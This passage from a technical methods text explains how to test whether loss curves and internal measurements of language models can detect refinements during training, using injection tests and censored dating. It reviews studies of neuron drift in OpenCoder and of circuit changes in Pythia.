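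With a threshold of 5, a lasting drop of one standard deviation takes about ten checkpoints to detect. For the token group, that drop is 0.05 nats, a quarter of the smallest drop that comparing two checkpoints can reliably detect. The invented refinement causes a drop ten times larger, which would trigger an alarm at the first checkpoint after it.

The threshold has to suit the length of the run. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, a threshold of 5 gives a false alarm about once every 940 checkpoints, so about 14% of quiet 143-checkpoint runs would contain one. A threshold of 6 lowers this to about 5%. False alarms are more common when checkpoints are correlated, since one random dip then counts several times, or when the trend line no longer fits.

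Change-point tests can also fail because the loss curve contains no usable signal. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, trained small image encoders on generated pictures, so the factors behind every picture were known. In nine of ten runs with default settings, simple readouts of the encoder suddenly became worse at recovering those factors and stayed worse, while the training loss kept falling.

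Kakati then applied CUSUM and two similar methods to eleven signals, including the loss, that a developer could monitor without knowing the factors. The best combination gave an alarm within ten epochs of the decline in 9 of 26 cases (35%), along with some false alarms. Kakati picked that combination after seeing the results, so 35% is an optimistic estimate of its power. With that power and a 5% false-alarm rate, the absence of an alarm would lower the probability of a decline only from 50% to 41%. The study tested three detection methods on small image models, so it doesn't show that a better method would fail. But it does provide a measured power for a loss-like signal, which most null results from loss curves lack.

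### The injection test

Power formulas assume a known noise distribution and a simple test. A real analysis also removes trends, excludes spikes and selects token groups, and each step can hide a real change or create a false one. An injection test measures the power of the whole procedure by adding artificial changes of known size to real measurements.

1. *Collect quiet series.* The researcher takes real loss curves on which she has no reason to suspect a change, with the same checkpoint spacing and similar noise.

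2. *Plant a change.* She lowers each curve by a sigmoid of chosen size $a$, date $\tau$ and sharpness $\lambda$:

$$\tilde L(t)=L(t)-a\,\sigma\big(\lambda(t-\tau)\big).$$

The sigmoid's width is $4.4/\lambda$ steps, as before. To plant a transient event, she adds a second sigmoid that brings the loss back up. She should draw the dates of the planted changes at random instead of placing them on checkpoints. If her procedure selects token groups, she has to plant the change in individual token losses before selecting the groups.

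3. *Run the full analysis.* The procedure must be the one she will use on the real question, with the same thresholds and exclusions. Ideally, whoever makes the judgement calls doesn't know which curves contain a planted change.

4. *Count the alarms.* On the altered curves, the share of alarms near the planted date gives the power. On the unaltered ones, the share of alarms gives the false-alarm rate.

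She should report power separately for each size, width and date, because a single average can hide the kinds of drop that a procedure misses. For example, it may find every abrupt drop and no gradual ones. Wilam's injections into measurements of a code model's neurons showed such a gap late in training, as the next section describes.

The number of injections limits how precisely power can be estimated. If the test finds 80 of 100 planted changes, the true power could easily be 8 points higher or lower. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, the test needs to raise no alarms on 59 independent quiet curves. One run rarely provides that many, because token groups from the same run share its checkpoint noise. Public repeated runs can help. Heineman and colleagues released benchmark results for the intermediate checkpoints of their twenty models, about 3,200 checkpoints.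 These results would be good practice material, even though most of them aren't losses.

An injection test checks only the analysis, so it can't reveal that the evaluation code reads the wrong checkpoint or that real refinements don't look like sigmoids. To catch these problems, the researcher needs a positive control, a real change that she knows is there. The formation of induction heads early in the same run would be convenient. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts an earlier method by Kaplan that combines positive controls with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model as if they came from different models, so any difference is a false alarm.

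### Transient events

For a transient event, the researcher also has to allow for the chance that no checkpoint falls within it. The overall power is approximately

$$\text{power}=P(\text{a checkpoint catches the event})\times P(\text{the test detects it}\mid\text{caught}).$$

If the invented refinement reverses after 200 steps and checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, the chance that a checkpoint catches it is 20%. The chance of then detecting it on the token group is close to 100%, so the overall power is about 20%, and a null result leaves a 46% probability that the refinement occurred. Using more text or choosing better tokens can't improve on this. With checkpoints 250 steps apart, the power would be about 80%, and a null result would leave a probability of 17%.

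### Dates near the ends of the record

Statisticians call a date censored when the data only place limits on it. A change between two checkpoints has a lower and an upper limit. If a mechanism already exists at the first checkpoint, its date has only an upper limit. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares three models, including OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model whose earliest released checkpoint comes after 20 billion tokens, or 0.4% of training. Anything that formed before then can't be dated more precisely from the released files.

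If a change hasn't happened by the last checkpoint, the data give only a lower limit on when it could happen, and researchers often mishandle these cases. Suppose a refinement occurs at steps 80,000, 95,000 and 110,000 in three runs, and hasn't occurred by step 143,000 in two others. Leaving out the last two runs gives a median of 95,000 steps. Counting them as "later than 143,000" gives the correct median of 110,000. Recording them as 143,000 gives the same median but makes the average too low. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, accounts for these lower limits.

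*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) uses a simpler method. It dates each new ability in the Pythia models to the midpoint between the first checkpoint with the right answer and the one before. It finds that first checkpoint by binary search, which needs about eight evaluations instead of 154. Binary search works only if the model never loses the ability once it has it. The paper checked that assumption for its own tasks, but it would fail for the name-completion dip.

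A model can also cross a threshold and later fall back below it. Truong found that small models that had learned modular addition sometimes dropped below 95% accuracy again much later. He dated the transition by the first crossing so that those late checkpoints wouldn't count as coming before it. But the first crossing isn't enough to show that a change lasted, because it could be noise.

Wilam's corrected rule for dating when a set of neurons stops changing requires at least one checkpoint before the crossing and two after it. If the crossing comes too late for that, Wilam treats the date as censored. Wilam corrected the rule because twelve of the 169 sets had seemed to settle at the same late checkpoint. The earlier method compared each checkpoint with a later one, and near the end of training the only later checkpoints left were close by, which made the neurons look more stable.

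The same rule would leave changes after step 141,000 of the invented run undecided. Gradual changes become undetectable earlier, since a refinement 20,000 steps wide and centred on the final step would be only half complete when training ended. By planting changes at different steps, the researcher can find where the test's power starts to fall, and she should limit her claim to changes before that point.

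### Forecasting emergence with a rule fixed in advance

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) used many of these safeguards when studying how induction heads form. The main experiment trained 45 tiny models on an artificial language. Thirty had two layers and saw text with repeated passages, so they could learn to copy repetitions. The other fifteen could not, either because their training data had no repetitions or because they had only one layer. Any alarm in these fifteen runs must be false, and most studies of loss curves have no such runs.

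Howe dated the emergence of copying to the point where repetition lowered the loss by at least 2 nats in two consecutive evaluations. An earlier definition, half of each run's maximum, had failed twice because one outlier could shift the maximum and therefore the date. The forecast used a known precursor, an attention head that looks at the previous token, and predicted that copying would emerge between 825 and 1,125 steps after the head's score reached 0.10.

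The precursor gave a median warning of 975 steps, while the best rule based on the training loss gave 50. Both ranked the runs equally well by when copying emerged, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The loss therefore tracked the timing of copying well, but it hardly changed beforehand. Copying affected a large share of the text, so this result is only weak evidence that the loss would also register small refinements.

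Howe then tested the rule, unchanged, on new models. The predicted range contained the event in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and 9 of 10 with a new language. But halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay, so the rule would have failed there. Howe replaced it with a proportional rule, in which copying emerges at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the precursor appears. The new rule succeeded in 5 of 5 new runs, though that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%.

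The original rule failed more seriously in a deliberately difficult test, which used a language where looking at the previous token is useful for its own sake. The precursor formed in all ten models that could not learn to copy, so the rule gave ten false alarms. A revised rule that also required some early improvement in copying gave none. Across the study, Howe reports no false alarms in 33 such runs with the suitable version of the rule, but at 95% confidence the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 9%.

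Howe published each prediction before the corresponding results and lists the ones that failed. The record is in Howe's own repository, which gives weaker assurance than registration with a third party. The study covers one ability in tiny models, and that ability has a well-understood precursor, which few late refinements have. The study's negative runs are easier to adapt to other cases. For a refinement of verb agreement, a researcher could continue training a late checkpoint on data without the relevant sentences and see whether her method still raises an alarm, although the model might also begin to forget the construction.

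### A reporting checklist

A report of a missing loss signal should include:

1. *The change under test.* State the token group, the stretch of training, and whether the change is supposed to last.
2. *The smallest effect of interest*, in nats, with the reason for it and the date on which it was fixed.
3. *The checkpoints.* Give their steps, the learning rate at each, the checks on the files, and any restarts or exclusions.
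4. *The noise floor*, with the number of checkpoints or runs used to estimate it and the correlation between neighbours.
5. *The number of comparisons*, including groups and intervals that the researcher tried and dropped.
6. *The minimum detectable effect* after correction for those comparisons.
7. *The estimated change* with its 90% interval, whether or not it is significant.
8. *The injection results* for each size, width and date, the false-alarm rate, and the number of curves behind both.
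9. *The shortest transient event* that the checkpoints were certain to catch, and the chance of catching shorter ones.
10. *Censored dates*, including the point near the end of the run after which the method can't confirm a change.
11. *Departures from the plan*, especially any rule changed after seeing the data.
12. *A conclusion with its limits.* For example: "Between steps 80,000 and 81,000, the loss on this token group changed by less than 0.25 nats. A change that reversed within the interval could have escaped detection."

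## Measuring inside the model when the loss stays flat

Even a very powerful test on the loss can't detect a refinement that leaves the loss unchanged, so the researcher has to measure the components that produce the model's predictions. In the invented run, a different attention head might take over verb agreement late in training without changing any verb's probability. Measurements of these components also have noise floors, and a change in the components doesn't always mean a change in the computation.

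### Tracking neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B

Wilam tracked the neurons behind 169 Python constructs, such as the "for" loop and the function "len", in OpenCoder-1.5B, an open model for writing code. The study uses 35 checkpoints from between 4.19 billion and 2.03 trillion training tokens, all at a constant learning rate. For the first 84 billion tokens, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. After that, each checkpoint has been trained on about 1.25 times as many tokens as the last, so the spacing grows from 5,000 to 91,000 steps.

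Wilam identified the neurons for each construct at each checkpoint as follows.

1. Run the model on 720 generated prompts that use the construct, and on 720 in which the same word has another role, such as "for" inside a comment.
2. For each of the model's 147,456 neurons, subtract its average activity on the second set of prompts from its average on the first. Express the result in units of that neuron's ordinary spread.
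3. Keep the 5% of neurons with the largest differences, which is 7,373 neurons.

Wilam then generated all the prompts a second time from the same design. At a single checkpoint, the sets selected using the two versions overlap by about 84%, compared with 5% for two random sets. So about 16% of a set seems to change even when the model is the same, and Wilam subtracts this figure from every change between checkpoints.

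The duplicate prompts use the same eight basic code templates per construct and differ only in the surrounding code. The 16% therefore excludes variation from the choice of templates, which Wilam estimates separately by resampling the eight.

### Flat loss and changing neurons

Wilam could measure the loss in this way for only 16 of the 169 constructs, where the grammar fixes or restricts the next token, such as the colon that must follow "for x in y". These constructs gave 24 series of losses. The loss fell in 15 of them between 4.19 and 84 billion tokens. Over the remaining 96% of training, it stayed flat in 20, rose in four and fell in none.

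Whether a loss series counts as flat depends partly on the threshold, since 14 of the 24 series count as rising under the strictest of nine settings. But there was little left to learn at these positions, even though the model's overall loss was still falling. The loss was already about 0.09 nats where the grammar forces a single token. Where it allows several, the loss was 0.55 to 0.59 nats, close to the 0.571 nats obtained by predicting from only those tokens' frequencies in the prompts.

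Wilam tested whether the model depended on the selected neurons by removing them and comparing the rise in loss with the rise from removing random sets of the same size.

| Training tokens | Median extra loss, in nats | 95% interval | Constructs whose set beat all 320 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.14 | 2 of 16 |
| 84 billion | 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.66 | 8 of 16 |
| 2.03 trillion | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 8 of 16 |

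Wilam concludes that the model's reliance on these neurons kept growing until the end of training. The evidence for growth after 84 billion tokens is weak, because the last two intervals overlap almost completely and the count in the final column stays at eight. The overlap doesn't rule out growth, since the same 16 constructs appear at every date and a paired comparison might be more precise, but Wilam gives no interval for the change itself. The size of the effect also depends on how the method calculates each neuron's ordinary spread. A simpler calculation gives 0.73 nats at the end of training instead of 0.40.

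Meanwhile, the sets' members kept changing. Over a gap of 20,000 to 30,000 steps, 40% of a set changed beyond the noise near 84 billion tokens, and 30% still did near the end. Wilam counts a set as settled if it keeps at least 70% of its members from one checkpoint to a later one and continues to do so until the end of the record. None of the 169 sets settled by this definition. The plan included trying other thresholds between 50% and 95%.

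Duplicate prompts measure only evaluation noise, so random movement of the weights could also explain some of this turnover. But if the sets only fluctuated around a fixed membership, checkpoints far apart would differ no more than checkpoints a short way apart. Around 84 billion tokens, the change beyond the noise was 19% over 1,000 steps and 40% over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, so at least some of the change seems to be lasting drift.

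As the selected neurons changed, their function moved at least partly to the new ones. By the end of training, only 14% of the neurons selected at 84 billion tokens were still in the current sets. Removing the old sets from the final model raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing random ones (interval −0.01 to 0.42). This was 0.28 nats less than the effect of removing the current sets (interval 0.11 to 0.77). The old neurons probably mattered less than the current ones, but because the first interval reaches 0.42, we can't conclude that they had stopped mattering.

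Neurons that left a set returned at some later checkpoint 57% of the time, compared with 17% for similar neurons that were outside the set at the same moment, but no complete set ever re-formed. Wilam favors the explanation that many sets of neurons can do the same job and that gradient noise moves the model among them. That would make this a loss-neutral refinement in which the computation stays the same. A rival prediction, that the neurons for common constructs would drift more slowly, failed at every checkpoint where Wilam tested it.

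### Power of the settling test

To test whether the method would have detected a set that settled, Wilam injected artificial settlings into the measured series at five points in training, from 84 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens. Each combination of point and shape received 338 injections.

| Injected settling | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Abrupt, at any of the five dates | 99.1–99.4% |
| Gradual, up to 500 billion tokens | 99.4–100% |
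| Gradual, at 1 or 1.5 trillion tokens | 0% |
| None | 0 of 338 (false alarms) |

The test misses late, gradual settling because it is still under way when the record ends. So the study provides good evidence against abrupt settling between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, but none against gradual settling in the second half of training. The false-alarm result is also less certain than it would be with 338 independent trials, because the trials reuse 169 series from one run.

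### The annealing branch

OpenCoder's developers also released an annealing branch that runs from 1.57 trillion to 1.67 trillion tokens, about 24,000 steps. Over equal numbers of steps, the neuron sets for all 169 constructs changed less on this branch.

The slowdown looks like an effect of the lower learning rate, but the mix of training data changed at the same time, so Wilam doesn't attribute it to either cause. The branch is also too short to determine when any settling occurred.

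The loss was not entirely flat here. It fell during the branch in five of the 24 series, and seven of the 23 that Wilam could compare ended clearly below their earlier floor. That floor was the lowest loss attainable only at the constant learning rate and on the old data. Either better data or the removal of extra loss from bouncing could explain the drop. The four-branch comparison described earlier would separate these explanations. Wilam proposes training the same model twice on the same data, once with a constant learning rate and once with a decaying one, which would take more compute.

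### Four measurement errors

Wilam found and corrected four errors, any of which could affect a similar study.

1. *Unequal gaps.* This is the error described earlier, which made twelve sets appear to settle near the end of the record.

2. *A branch that was too short.* Checkpoints on the annealing branch are so close together that nearly every set passed the settling threshold from the start. All 169 seemed to settle at the first annealing checkpoint, until Wilam corrected the rule.

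3. *A moving unit of measurement.* The analysis plan called for the raw size of each construct's response, but the code divided it by the neurons' ordinary spread. That spread shrank during training, so the standardised response rose for 144 constructs while the raw response fell for 148.

4. *Dividing by the number of steps.* An early draft divided the turnover across a wide gap by its length and reported a roughly constant rate of change. But turnover doesn't grow in proportion to the gap. Near 84 billion tokens, dividing the 40% change over about 25,000 steps gives 1.6% per 1,000 steps, a twelfth of the 19% measured directly. Comparing equal gaps shows that the change slowed throughout training.

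Wilam corrected the settling rule after seeing the data, which would normally be suspicious. But the corrections removed apparent support for the hypothesis Wilam had written down in advance, that the neurons would settle. The continuing turnover at equal gaps also doesn't depend on the settling rule.

The study's scope is still limited. It is a single-author preprint about one training run, using synthetic prompts. It has no loss measurements to compare with the neuron changes for 153 of the constructs. Wilam also selected neurons by how strongly they respond, not by whether they affect the output, so many of the 7,373 could have no effect on it. The evidence for an internal change that leaves the loss flat therefore comes mainly from the 16 constructs with both loss measurements and removal experiments.

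### Verb agreement in Pythia

Yao and colleagues chose parts by their effect on the model's answers, in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and ten runs of the 410-million-parameter one. They measured the log-probability gap $G$ between the right verb and the wrong one. For a part $C$, they then computed

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{G-G_{C\leftarrow\text{avg}}}{G},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{G-G_{C\leftarrow\text{swap}}}{G-G_{\text{swap}}}.$$

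Here $G_{C\leftarrow\text{avg}}$ is the gap after replacing the part's activity with its average. $G_{C\leftarrow\text{swap}}$ is the gap after replacing it with activity from a sentence whose subject has the opposite grammatical number. $G_{\text{swap}}$ is the gap on that other sentence, still measured in favour of the original verb. In the final 1-billion-parameter model, $G$ was 3.48. The circuit consisted of 18 neurons and one head, and replacing their activity with its average reduced the gap to 0.76, so the circuit's necessity was 78%.

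The table shows results for that model throughout training. A head's score is the lower of its necessity and sufficiency, and the neuron count is how many neurons at the subject are needed to reach 50% on both measures.

| Step | Neurons needed | Score of the early main head | Score of the late main head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | below 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 21.6% |
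| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 67.1% |

The change in the leading head is far too large and consistent to dismiss as noise. The new head had already overtaken the old one by step 18,000, so the change was not only late in training. In all ten smaller runs, the set of three most important heads differed between steps 2,000 and 143,000, but the leading head changed in only six.

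The neurons were more stable than the heads. Of the 21 neurons that mattered at step 18,000 in the larger model, 18 were still in the circuit at the end, now mostly sending their information through the new head. This is consistent with Wilam, because a few dozen neurons chosen for their effect on one task can persist while a set of 7,373 chosen by response strength keeps changing.

The evidence that circuits keep shrinking late in training is mixed. Between steps 18,000 and 143,000, the number of neurons needed fell in five of the eight smaller runs without loss spikes, stayed the same in one and rose in two. It also rose in the larger model. Yao and colleagues tested circuit sizes only at powers of two and interpolated between them, so modest differences, such as 21 versus 31, may not mean much.

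In one of the two runs with loss spikes, the neuron count jumped at about step 83,000, although agreement accuracy held up. None of the 12 neurons that mattered at step 50,000 was among the 30 that mattered at the end. The other run had its setback at about step 123,000, and its accuracy also fell. The model relearned agreement, but its circuit grew from 35 neurons to 255. The timing of the reorganisation matches the spikes in both runs, but two runs with widely spaced checkpoints don't show that the spikes caused it.

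Stable accuracy also doesn't prove that any of these changes left the loss unchanged. The final 1-billion-parameter model's loss on the correct verb in the test sentences was 4.05 nats, because many words other than a verb could come next. The correct verb's probability can therefore rise or fall substantially while staying above the wrong verb's.

### Semantic roles in Pythia

A semantic role is the part a phrase plays in an event. A model should predict a destination such as "office" after "The courier delivered the package to the", and an instrument such as "truck" if the prompt ends in "with the" instead. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, used pairs like these to track circuits for eight roles, mainly in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model.

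They used attribution, which estimates the effect of each connection instead of testing every one directly. For a connection from part $u$ to part $v$, the score is

$$S_{u\to v}=\Delta_u\cdot\bar g_v,$$

where $\Delta_u$ is the difference in the output of $u$ between the two prompts. The term $\bar g_v$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$, averaged over five points between the prompts. At each checkpoint, they kept the 200 connections with the largest scores.

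By the end of training, 20 parts accounted for 90–92% of the total score in the four roles that they report in detail. This is less concentrated than it sounds, because the circuits contained only 31 to 36 parts. The timings for those roles were:

| Role | Circuit needed from step | Main parts stable from step | Estimated change point | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary | Never met the criterion | 50,000 | 10,000 | 128 to 10,000 |
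| Instrument | 32 | 128 | 50,000 | 128 to 10,000 |
| Location | 128 | 128 | 10,000 | 128 to 10,000 |
| Time | 512 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 128 to 114,000 |

Some of these results are hard to reconcile. The estimated change point for instruments lies outside its own interval. According to the caption, all four circuits had stabilised by about 2,000 steps, but two of the entries are later. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that circuits take shape before the model needs them, but the table shows the opposite order for the instruments and time circuits. Even if the results were consistent, the claim that a circuit is indispensable at step 32, after about 67 million tokens, would need strong evidence.

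Aljaafari and colleagues' main conclusion is that these circuits develop gradually rather than abruptly, and they repeat it in the abstract of the version published in 2026. They infer this from the wide intervals around the change points. But a wide interval shows only that the data can't date the change precisely. The change could be gradual, or it could be abrupt and measured with too much noise. An injection test like Wilam's would show whether their method can detect an abrupt change.

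They also define an optional rule that estimates the noise from the first two checkpoints. As calculated earlier, the true noise could be up to 32 times that estimate, even if those checkpoints were representative of later training.

### The local learning coefficient

The measures so far require the researcher to know which ability to examine. The local learning coefficient doesn't, because it describes the loss surface around a checkpoint as a whole. Suppose $V(\varepsilon)$ is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the checkpoint's. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks,

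$$V(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

ignoring a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. On a bowl-shaped loss it is half the number of weights, and any direction in which the weights can move without changing the loss adds nothing. A lower coefficient therefore means that the model needs less precise weights to do what it does.

Researchers estimate it by perturbing the weights at random, with a penalty for raising the loss, and measuring how much the loss rises on average:

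$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\big(\langle L(w)\rangle-L(w^*)\big).$$

Here $w^*$ are the checkpoint's weights, $\langle L(w)\rangle$ is the average loss of the perturbed weights, $n$ is the number of data samples and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Hoogland and colleagues used this coefficient to divide the training of a small language model into five stages, placing the boundaries where the coefficient levelled off. The model has 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads, with no neurons in between. It learned common pairs of tokens in the first stage and longer common sequences in the second. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) report in *Embryology of a Language Model* that the induction circuit formed during the third and fourth stages, which ended at about steps 9,000 and 17,500.

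The fifth stage covers the remaining 65% of training, and Hoogland and colleagues did not identify what changed inside the model during it. The coefficient may have registered one refinement that nobody has found yet, or many small ones. It can't distinguish these by itself because it is a single number for the entire model.

A constant coefficient doesn't rule out a loss-neutral refinement either. In the two-weight model from the section on loss spikes, the loss is zero wherever $w_1w_2=1$. The coefficient $\lambda$ is one half everywhere along that valley, so a catapult from one point to another would change the weights without changing $\lambda$. The same is true if two identical attention heads swap functions.

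### Susceptibilities

Susceptibilities use similar random perturbations but connect one part of the model with one token in context. The researcher perturbs only the weights of a chosen part $C$ and calculates

$$\chi^C_{xy}=-\operatorname{Cov}\big[L(w)-L(w^*),\;\ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\big],$$

where $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on token $y$ after context $x$. If damage to an attention head hurts this token more than the average token, the susceptibility is negative, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. A positive value suggests that the head works against it.

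The model has 16 attention heads, so each token in context gets 16 numbers. Wang, Baker and colleagues used these numbers to plot the tokens on a two-dimensional map, and saw tokens from repeated passages separate from the others as the induction circuit formed. They also found a group of space and line-break tokens that nobody had noticed in this model before, and concluded that part of the model counts spaces. The maps looked similar in four runs with different seeds.

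For the head takeover in the invented run, susceptibilities would work better than the local learning coefficient. The old head's values on verbs should move towards zero and the new head's should become negative, even if the loss on those verbs stays the same. The shift could be hard to see without averaging over many verbs, because differences between individual heads accounted for only a small share of the variance in the small model. A single direction, mostly whether the heads on average support or oppose a token, explained 98.8% of the variance at step 900 and 95.2% at the end.

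### Noise floors for internal measures

For each internal measure, the table lists the main sources of evaluation noise, how to estimate the noise, and what a change larger than the noise would mean.

| Measure | Source of noise | How to estimate it | What a real change shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership of a neuron set | Choice of prompts, and neurons close to the cutoff | Select the set twice with duplicate prompts | Different neurons respond, possibly doing the same job |
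| Effect of removing neurons | Choice of prompts and of random control sets | Resample the prompts and use many control sets | The model depends on these neurons more or less than before |
| Necessity and sufficiency of a head | Choice of sentences and of the average activity used as a replacement | Repeat with new sentences and a new average | Information takes a different route |
| Attribution circuit | Choice of prompts, approximate gradients and the cutoff | Repeat with duplicate prompts, then test the main parts by removing them | The estimated wiring has changed |
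| Local learning coefficient | Random perturbations and choice of text | Repeat with new random numbers and text but the same settings | The loss surface has a different shape, for an unknown reason |
| Susceptibility | Random perturbations and choice of tokens | Repeat the perturbations and split the tokens into halves | A token depends on different parts |

These repetitions all use a single checkpoint, so they don't measure checkpoint noise. As with the loss, the researcher can estimate this noise from matched pairs of checkpoints in a quiet stretch of the run. But if the model's parts drift constantly, as OpenCoder's seem to, there may be no quiet stretch. She can then only check whether her mechanism changed by an unusually large amount compared with similar mechanisms over the same steps.

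### A new computation or the same one in different parts

No measure in the table can show by itself that a model has started to compute something differently. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits at all 154 checkpoints of several Pythia models. Yao and colleagues summarise that work as finding that a circuit's parts and size could change while the underlying algorithm stayed the same.

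Tracing where a head gets its information provides better evidence. In Yao and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model, the early heads took the subject's number almost entirely from the subject. The later head also took it from the subject, but increasingly from the preposition as well, such as "to" in "the key to the cabinet". By the end, swapping only what the later head read at the subject produced 38% of the full shift towards the other verb, and swapping only what it read at the preposition produced 18%. The model had therefore started passing some of this information through the preposition, which is more than a change in which head carries it.

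The researcher can also compare the early and late mechanisms on unusual sentences, since different computations may agree on simple cases and disagree on harder ones. When Yao and colleagues added an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", the sufficiency of their final circuit dropped from 83% to 42%. The model still scored the right verb higher by about the same margin, so parts outside the circuit must have contributed more. A researcher who tested only the original kind of sentence could miss a refinement in those parts.
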